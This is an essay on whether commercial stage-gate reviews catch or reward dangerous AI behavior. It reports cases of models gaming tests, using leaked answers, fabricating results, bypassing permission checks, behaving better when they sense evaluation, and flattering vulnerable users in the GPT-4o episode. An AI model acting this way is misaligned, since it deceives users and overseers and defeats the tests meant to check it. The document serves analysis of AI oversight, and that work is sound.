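# Do commercial review processes keep out dangerous AI behavior or let it through?

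## What does a commercial review ask, and what is dangerous AI behavior?

Companies usually review a new product several times during development. At each review, managers look at what the project has produced so far and decide whether to keep funding it. In these commercial reviews, they mainly consider whether customers will buy the product (marketability), how sure the company can be of the result (predictability) and what it will cost. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies hold such reviews too, and use some of them to decide whether to give the public a system that can write software, spend money online or advise millions of people. Some AI systems behave in ways that could do serious harm. The question is whether commercial reviews tend to stop those systems, let them through, or push the risky work to places where fewer people check it.

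### Stages and gates

The best-known form of such a review is the stage-gate process, in which each stage of work ends in a meeting, called a gate, where managers decide whether to fund the next stage. NASA ran phased reviews in the 1960s, but they did not consider markets. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, added commercial criteria and coined the name in 1988.

Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes a search for ideas followed by five stages: a quick look at the concept, a business case, development, testing, and launch. A gate stands before each stage. Cooper's older account, *Doing it Right*, gives the question at the first gate as "Does the idea merit any work?" At the second gate, managers ask whether the idea justifies an extensive investigation, and at the third, where heavy spending begins, they ask whether the business case is sound. Spending and the quality of information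 both rise with each stage. Cooper compares this to a poker game in which the bets grow as more cards are turned up.

Senior managers from several departments review the project at the gate. Cooper calls them gatekeepers, and they control the staff and money the project needs next. For large projects, the business's leadership team takes part from the third gate on. Cooper says the gatekeepers together consider technical feasibility, market potential, operational readiness and financial impact. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, surveyed 211 businesses and found that 70.8% had designated gatekeepers. Some firms leave small, low-risk projects to junior managers and bring in senior ones for the decisions to develop and to launch.

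Gatekeepers can make five decisions. "Go" approves the project along with a plan, resources and a date for the next gate, while "kill" ends all work and spending. "Hold" means the project passes but must wait, usually because better projects need the same people. "Recycle" sends the team back to finish work that was due at the meeting. Some firms add a "conditional go", an approval that depends on the team completing certain actions or on a later event.

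Practice is looser than this. In about half of the businesses that Cooper and Edgett surveyed, gate meetings produced no decision and served as project updates. Schmidt (1996) observed in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* that managers often carry projects past a gate despite ominous forecasts. For *New Product Development Processes in The Australian FMCG Industry*, Davis, Chelliah and Minter (2014) interviewed ten managers at two food and drink companies. Lion Nathan took entirely new products through five gates and sent line extensions and low-risk projects down a three-gate express route. At National Foods, senior managers sometimes pushed projects through, and staff often skipped post-launch reviews. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, but the express route may matter for AI because a new version of an existing model can look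 a lot like a line extension.

Estimates of how many companies work this way depend on how loosely one counts. Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop products used the process, and a 2021 survey by the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body, in which about 54% of firms worldwide used it or something similar. He holds the trademark in Canada and Europe and co-founded the firm that sells the process, so the higher figure deserves some caution. Cooper and Edgett found that nearly three-quarters of the businesses they studied had a formal process of some kind, but only 44.9% reported using it heavily.

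### What gatekeepers judge

Whether a gate stops an unsafe project depends partly on whether safety is a condition or a score. A project must meet every condition to pass, while gatekeepers add up its scores, often from 0 to 10 each, to rank it against other projects. Suppose a company scores six commercial criteria and one for safety, and approves any project with at least 42 points out of 70. A project that scores 8 on every commercial criterion and 0 on safety has 48 points and passes. If safety were a condition, the same project would fail. Firms also differ in how strictly they apply conditions. The PDMA Handbook's *Gates Types and Their Components* contrasts rigid gates, where missing a single threshold can stop a project, with flexible ones, where some tasks may move ahead before the project has met every criterion.

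The criteria themselves vary little from one list to the next. Stage-Gate, the company that sells Cooper's process, uses six:

- strategic fit, meaning whether the project suits the company's plans;
- product advantage over competitors;
- market attractiveness, which includes the market's size and growth;
- technical feasibility;
- use of the company's existing strengths;
- financial reward set against risk.

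*Criteria employed for go/no-go decisions when developing successful highly innovative products* (Carbonell-Foulquié, Munuera-Alemán and Rodríguez-Escudero, 2004) covers 77 such products and sorts the criteria into five similar groups, including customer acceptance. Product advantage, market attractiveness and customer acceptance all concern marketability. Technical feasibility largely concerns predictability, and the financial criteria cover cost and return. "Risk" in these lists generally means risk to the company's investment.

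Managers use different criteria at different gates. *Industrial companies' evaluation criteria in new product development gates* (Hart, Hultink and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 166 managers in two countries. At the early screening gates, the managers stressed technical feasibility, market potential and intuition. Once the product existed, they looked at its performance, its quality and whether the team had stayed within budget. During and after launch, they looked at customer acceptance and satisfaction and at unit sales. Market acceptance mattered at every gate. The pattern held across firms of different sizes and strategies. *Decision Gate 1*, the University at Buffalo's digest of research for product developers, adds that 70 to 75% of these Dutch and British companies used technical feasibility to screen ideas.

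Wang and Lee (2011) asked 87 Taiwanese technology manufacturers a similar question in *Criteria Deployment at Evaluation Gates Under different New Product Development Strategies*. The table gives the three most common criteria at each gate among the roughly thirty firms with highly innovative products.

| Gate | Most used criteria (share of firms) |
|---|---|
| Initial screening | Market potential (58%), technical feasibility (58%), product uniqueness (35%) |
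| Decision on the business case | Sales volume (45%), profit objectives (45%), sales objectives (42%) |
| Product testing | Quality (55%), technical feasibility (42%), product performance (35%) |
| Testing before the market launch | Customer satisfaction (42%), time to market (35%), customer acceptance (29%) |
| Review after launch | Customer satisfaction (52%), market share (48%), profit objectives (42%) |

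One paragraph of the paper's results describes companies on the Tehran Stock Exchange and evidently belongs to a different study. The percentages therefore deserve little weight, although the pattern agrees with what Hart and colleagues found.

Wang and Lee gave their respondents twenty criteria, adapted from Hart and colleagues and related work. None of them covers harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Respondents could choose only from this list, so the survey cannot show whether managers consider such harm. They also answered about products that had launched successfully, so the survey doesn't cover why managers stopped projects.

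Some other review criteria do cover harm to outsiders. Wang and Lee's review of older work notes that a 1985 study by Ronkainen included legality and safety among its product criteria. Some template checklists have a yes-or-no item on whether the project meets the company's environmental, health and safety policies. Governments sometimes go further. The British government's workbook for reviewing public projects, *Gate 1 review business justification*, includes tests for net zero emissions and adaptation to climate change. In a company, harm to outsiders seems to come up at the gate mainly as a question about compliance, or indirectly, when managers expect lawsuits or lost customers. A compliance question works well where a detailed standard exists, as it does for the wiring of a power drill. For AI behavior, the answer depends heavily on what the company has chosen to put in its own policy.

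Cooper himself now wants gates that are easier to pass. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) point out that only 30% of the projects that companies approve for development succeed in the market. They conclude that managers should stop trying to perfect the go-or-kill decision. Gatekeepers would instead ask "is there a good reason not to move ahead?" and otherwise grant a conditional go, then learn from tests and customers. Between gates, they suggest tracking each project's punctuality, economic value, likelihood of success, value added per dollar and a go-or-kill recommendation. This advice is sensible for a product whose faults a company can fix after launch, but much less so where the first serious fault could injure people who never agreed to take part in the test.

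### How a board's review differs

A board of directors oversees the whole company on behalf of its shareholders or, at a nonprofit, in service of its mission. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and large commitments, and typically meets only a few times a year. Directors usually see management's summary of many projects and may never vote on an individual product, whereas a gatekeeper sees one project's results and can withhold its next round of money.

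A board has more power than a gate review but usually less information. Directors also have legal duties to the company, which give them a reason to ask about scandal and liability as well as sales. A board can get more involved by setting up a safety committee that reviews individual releases.

### From training to release

Developers build an AI model in stages that resemble Cooper's. They first decide how much of their budget to spend on computing power for training. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers and on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

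Next, staff measure what the model can do, and testers try to provoke harmful conduct. Many leading companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Employees may start using the model in their own work, for instance to write the company's software, before testing has finished. This internal deployment can continue even if the model never goes on sale.

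Companies often release a model in steps, first to selected customers and later to the general public. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and after that nobody can recall the model. Developers also keep changing models already in use. They may test a change in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others get the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond.

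A company can hold a review at several points along this route:

- before training, when managers know the likely cost and can only guess at the behavior;
- before internal deployment;
- before release, in the release review, where the company decides whether to offer the model to customers;
- before an update, unless the company treats updates as routine maintenance;
- after release, when complaints and incidents may lead it to withdraw the model.

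Large AI models differ from ordinary products in two ways. First, in Cooper's scheme, canceling a project early saves most of the money, but the developer of a large model has to pay for the training run before anyone can test the finished system, so a release review can reject the model only after that money is spent. Second, a model deployed internally may be running commands on real computers weeks before the release review. A company that reviews only releases has no review before that use begins.

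### Five kinds of dangerous behavior

Dangerous behavior here means conduct by an AI system that could cause serious harm. Such behavior is different from capability. A model may have learned enough chemistry to describe a poison, but the dangerous behavior is giving the recipe to someone who asks. Words such as "deception" describe what the system does and leave open whether it has anything like an intention.

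Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Most flattery is harmless, but some could be fatal, such as when a man tells a chatbot that he feels well and has decided to stop taking his heart medicine, and the chatbot congratulates him on listening to his body.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a bug in a program so that it passes its tests, and the model might leave the bug in place and rewrite the tests so that any program would pass.

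Deception is giving people a false impression. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, might delete a customer's records by mistake and then report that they never existed.

An AI system takes unauthorized action when it does something that nobody with the authority to permit it has permitted. For example, an agent told to tidy up a test database might find a password in a file and use it to change the live database.

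Help to attackers covers cases where the system does what a malicious user wants, such as writing a program to break into a hospital's computers. The customer may be satisfied, and the victims are people the company has never dealt with.

One incident can involve several kinds of dangerous behavior. A model that rewrites the tests and then claims to have fixed the program is both reward hacking and deceiving.

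### Three possible answers

Commercial reviews might keep dangerous behavior out. An agent that deletes records is both dangerous and a poor product, so managers who care about quality, reliability and lawsuits have commercial reasons to stop it.

Commercial reviews might instead let dangerous behavior through because none of their criteria address the harm, or even favor it because users enjoy the behavior or because safeguards would add expense and delay. The relative pass rate distinguishes these possibilities. It is the share of dangerous projects that a review approves, divided by the share of sound projects that it approves. If reviewers approve 20 of 100 dangerous projects and 40 of 100 sound ones, the rate is 0.5, and the review keeps danger out to some extent, though 20 dangerous projects still get through. If they approve 40 of each, the rate is 1, and the review doesn't separate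 dangerous projects from sound ones. If they approve 60 dangerous projects and 40 sound ones, the rate is 1.5, and the review favors dangerous projects. To calculate the rate for a real company, someone would have to judge which projects were dangerous without relying on the review's verdict, and would need information about the projects the company stopped, which companies seldom publish.

Reviews might instead move the danger elsewhere. A team whose project fails at a gate may continue without approval, a practice known as bootlegging. A company may decline to sell a model but still use it internally, or the people who believed in the project may leave and build it at a firm with easier reviews. The relative pass rate misses these cases because a stopped project counts as a danger kept out even when the work continues.

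The three answers can all be true at once, each for different behaviors. For example, a review that reliably catches the agent that deletes records could still let through the chatbot that flatters the man with the heart condition.

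## Which dangers would a commercial review catch, miss or reward?

A commercial review changes the share of released products that are dangerous only if it approves dangerous projects at a different rate from sound ones. If managers reject nine in ten projects of each kind, the company releases fewer dangerous products, but they make up the same share of what it releases.

### The arithmetic of a gate

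The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of dangerous projects divided by the number of sound ones:

odds of danger after the gate = odds of danger before the gate × relative pass rate

Suppose a company has D dangerous projects and S sound ones, and managers approve a fraction p of the dangerous projects and a fraction q of the sound ones. They then approve pD dangerous projects and qS sound ones. The ratio of dangerous to sound projects is D/S before review and D/S × p/q among the approved projects, where p/q is the relative pass rate.

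In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 20 are dangerous, so the odds of danger are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Managers approve half of the 80 sound projects, or 40. How many dangerous projects they approve depends on what kind of fault those projects have.

| Kind of fault | Dangerous projects approved | Relative pass rate | Odds after the gate | Dangerous share of approved projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
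| Erratic, and customers notice it | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 of 42 (4.8%) |
| Invisible | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 | 0.25 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Pleasing to users | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16 of 56 (28.6%) |

Even when the fault pleases users, managers stop four dangerous projects, so they could truthfully report that the review reduced the number of dangerous releases. However, a larger share of the company's releases would be dangerous than if there had been no review. The number matters most if a single release could cause a disaster, but the share is probably the better guide for everyday harms that depend on which product people use.

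When a project goes through several gates, their relative pass rates multiply. Two gates with rates of 0.2 would cut the dangerous share from 20% to about 1%, while two with rates of 1.6 would raise it to 39%. Gates with a rate of 1 would leave it unchanged, however many there were. The 1% is optimistic, because the dangerous projects that survive one gate are likely to be those whose faults are hardest to see, so managers at the next gate would probably catch fewer of them.

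All of these pass rates are invented. What reasoning can do is suggest which dangerous behaviors belong in which row of the table.

### Sorting the behaviors

Unauthorized action is the clearest example of a fault that customers notice. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Even managers who care only about sales want such a fault fixed.

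That holds only if the fault is common enough to show up before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored during internal deployment. A reviewer who read 1,000 outputs would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing a single case, yet at that rate a million outputs could contain up to 100.

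A commercial review usually misses reward hacking, because a program that passes its tests looks like one that works. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks in which the answer was already in the files, such as in a newer copy of the same software. The model used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The customer gets working code either way, and a manager who looks only at results would credit the model with skill it may not have.

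A commercial review also misses deception when checking a claim takes more work than believing it. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run anything. Anthropic's researchers decoded the model's internal activity into words and confirmed that the model had registered the result as made up. A customer without such tools would have had to run the two strategies against each other to check the claim.

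Sycophancy is one of the faults that please users, at least to the extent that people enjoy agreement more than correction, which experiments can test. Helping attackers is another, since the attacker is the user. Lies ordered by a business also please the customer, though they mislead the business's readers. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to write claims it had recognized as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a business's standing instructions called for them. Managers have a commercial reason to reject such a system only if someone other than the satisfied customer can penalize the company.

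One behavior can fit more than one row. Customers notice flattery as a fault when there is enough of it to irritate them. An agent that skips an approval step and finishes the job early may please its user. Anthropic judged that the workarounds it found in Mythos 5.1 served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

### Systems that behave well only when tested

Managers at a gate can react only to behavior that someone has seen by the day of the meeting. Suppose an agent deletes records in ordinary use but not in situations that resemble a test. Customers would notice the fault, but only after release. At the gate, the project would look as good as a sound one, so managers would approve it half of the time instead of one time in ten. If half of the 20 dangerous projects behaved this way, managers would approve five of those ten and one of the other ten. Six of the 46 approved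 projects would then be dangerous, or 13%, compared with 4.8% if all the faults were visible at the gate.

Researchers have only partly settled whether real systems do this. Many models can tell a test from real use to some degree, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that, across 15 models, the ability grows predictably with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes this. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the internal signal weakened from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. Size may not be the main factor. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level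 of American models within a few months.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters to a commercial review only if it changes what the model does. A blog post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives evidence that it can. Peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released that month, a task that invited cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

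Peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of traps, where it appeared to cheat about a third as often as the next-best model. A closer look showed that, when describing its solutions, the model sometimes gave numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited weak grading in a programming task that was not designed as a trap. Easily noticed cheating had fallen, but less noticeable kinds continued at about the same rate as in an earlier model. The work took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative, but this pattern is what we would expect to see if a fault moved from the top row of the table to the middle one.

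Anthropic's own measurements point the same way but don't establish the size of the effect. For Mythos 5.2, which was released with Fable 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts had internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. Anthropic came closer to such an estimate for an older model, Opus 4.6. In a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company says that suppressing the internal signal modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with misuse.

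Other results weaken this worry. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models. The models' answers changed little or not at all. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

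If tests generally make agents look worse than they are, reviews will pass fewer dangerous systems and hold back more sound ones. Even so, Hsu and Arnesen's results are a problem for reviewers, because they suggest that a safety score partly reflects what the model took the test to be about. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

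Test awareness can also raise the scores managers want to see. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. Managers who ranked projects by that benchmark would have rewarded this fault.

### Why safety might be part of quality

The pass rates also depend on how much a company cares about the faults it finds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, gave an early account of why an AI company would care, starting from the standard economics of product safety. Customers who know that a product is unsafe refuse to buy it or pay less. The company's reputation suffers, injured people sue, and governments may impose burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and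 regulators for years therefore has selfish reasons to be careful. Most people at these companies also don't want to hurt anyone, so an analysis based on profit alone is something of a worst case.

Some AI customers seem to pay for safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits Anthropic's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big businesses, though it is hard to tell how much of that success came from the quality of its models.

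Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, put this reasoning into a mathematical model. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency pays through lost reputation or a fine. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

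Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β is how quickly more data helps. If β is one half, four times as much data halves the accident cost. An agency with lower costs takes business from its rivals, so each has an extra reason to invest in safety. In this model, competition therefore improves safety, and the agencies together generally invest more in it than would maximize the industry's profit.

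The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through the fees it charges. It may therefore invest too little, and it also conducts the release review. In Tsoy's model, an accident matters only to the extent that it costs a firm money, and catastrophes are excluded by design. The argument seems sound within those limits, but much depends on whether harm actually costs the company money.

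Pollution cases offer evidence on whether a company's reputation suffers when it harms people who aren't its customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost share value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, which suggests that little of the loss came from damage to their reputations. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and found the same in more recent data. People who live near a factory usually aren't its customers, just as a hospital hit by a cyberattack usually isn't a customer of the company whose model wrote the malicious program. The parallel isn't exact, because a business might take a model's usefulness to criminals as a warning about its own data.

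*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the economic literature and finds that, in theory, some liability usually moves companies closer to the right level of care, though in practice more liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety. It also finds that reputation becomes less effective as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. This is compatible with Tsoy, who assumes that accidents cost the agencies money and asks what competition does in that case.

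### Why it might not be

Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect cockpit software, so they can't tell which model is safer and pay more for it. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on finding out.

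Some harm also falls on people who aren't customers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, pedestrians had as much reason to worry as the drivers, but only the drivers were customers. Courts buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant has the most to lose from an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the victim's consent. It adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace.

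Rare disasters weaken the quality argument further, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a system with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $10 million, because bankruptcy limits what it pays to $10 billion. A safeguard that removes the danger for $50 million would be well worth the cost to society, but not to the shareholders. Even careful, well-informed reviewers would reject it if they correctly weighed financial reward against the company's risk.

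Competition between developers may make all of this worse. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which each company values first place more than second. If one spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut back too. They end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the same pressure at the release stage, where a company that delays for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one.

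The race argument depends on first place being very valuable, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. It also matters who would suffer in a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that share a risk of disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low and do not race when it is high, although hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Racing should therefore worry people most where the danger falls on others or the racers underestimate it.

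Drug companies compete hard to be first but seldom race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and market pressure prevent this by making failures expensive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees and argues that AI mostly lacks those restraints. That has changed somewhat since, and Anthropic now lists a Californian transparency law and a European code of practice among the rules it works under. But neither requires developers to get approval for each model, as drug companies must for each drug.

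The two arguments mostly concern different harms. The case for safety as quality is strong for faults that are frequent, easy to trace and harmful to paying customers, but weak for sycophancy that users enjoy, help to attackers and rare catastrophes. The weak cases include the dangers people worry about most.

### How commercial criteria change the work before the gate

So far we have assumed a fixed mix of projects, with 20 dangerous ones in every 100. But teams know what gatekeepers will measure, and they plan their work accordingly.

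*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores expect teachers to neglect teaching curiosity and clear writing. Factory workers on piece rates may turn out more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines they share. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

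In one economic model, an owner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. The model assumes that the contractor has one stock of effort to divide as he likes, that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless to the owner if he puts no effort into the unmeasured part. Under these assumptions, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. With any such bonus, he would put all his effort into speed, because attention to detail takes the same effort and earns nothing. Without one, he has no reason to prefer speed and can divide his effort as the owner asks.

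More generally, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder work on the unmeasured task makes further work on that same task. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the formula gives a negative bonus.

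An AI team is in a similar position when its managers judge projects at the gate on benchmark scores, cost and launch date, but not on the search for rare faults. Engineers who might have looked for those faults work on the scores instead. This raises the odds that a project is dangerous before it reaches the gate, which the relative pass rate doesn't measure. Suppose managers approve 10% of dangerous projects and half of sound ones. If 30 projects in 100 are dangerous, they approve 3 dangerous projects and 35 sound ones, so 7.9% of approved projects are dangerous. If 20 in 100 were dangerous, the same approval rates would give 4.8%.

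The analogy is loose, since a commercial review funds projects rather than paying wages, and many engineers care about safety for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom also make an exception for cases where work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, so that rewarding the first brings more of both. Training an agent to follow instructions closely may be one such case, because it both satisfies customers and makes the agent less likely to touch a live database. Finding out how a chatbot could help an attacker does little for customer satisfaction, and it takes time from the same engineers.

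## Do users prefer the safer system?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT, largely because it had done better than the alternatives in a trial with real users. The company withdrew it within days. The trial was good evidence that people enjoy agreement more than correction.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, went wrong. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

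OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and software adjusts the model to write more answers like the highly rated ones. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

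The update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Hands-on testing | Staff experts' impressions after long use | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
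| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The company also had tests for deception and for hallucination (confidently inventing facts), but used them more to track progress than to block launches. The update therefore had to pass tests for misuse by attackers, but it was not scored on whether it flattered vulnerable users.

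*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and sent the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

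The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers overrode a specific objection.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of subjective impressions alone, despite good evaluations and a good A/B test. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the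 previous version, which took about a day.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. In another, the chatbot said it was proud of a user for speaking the truth so clearly after the user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

Flattery probably helped HH win the trial, so the review was more likely to approve a sycophantic candidate than a sound one. That would put the relative pass rate above 1, at least for this kind of fault and this kind of test. One launch is not enough to estimate how far above 1 it is, and OpenAI has not published how sycophantic the losing versions were.

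OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It concluded that no launch is small. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, and firms tend to treat line extensions just as lightly.

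The first promise matters most because it lets a model's behavior stop a release, rather than just being something managers weigh. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps this promise. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### How much daily use counted

Return visits had been an important measure at OpenAI for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, despite doubts from some researchers, who asked why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, managers were paying close attention to how many users came back each day or week. OpenAI says that people return to a product that is useful to them.

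According to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. One person who worked on the model said the method gave daily use a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

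OpenAI faced the same pressures again after the scandal. In August 2025, it released GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, chief executive Sam Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback against expert review and safety systems. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed employees, but the two newspapers' accounts are consistent with each other and agree with OpenAI's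 on the main points.

Daily use has another weakness as a test of quality, because people who are doing badly may also use a product heavily. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for a month and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, but in either case a company that measures success by return visits will count these people among its most satisfied customers.

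Averages can also obscure rare harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If the new version made all seven much worse and the other 9,993 users slightly happier, the average result would still improve.

### Experiments on flattery

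An A/B test compares whole products, so it can't show whether users liked HH for its flattery or for something else. Experiments can change the flattery alone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

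In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. The disputes came from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Participants then rated the adviser and their own conduct, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, in points on those scales.

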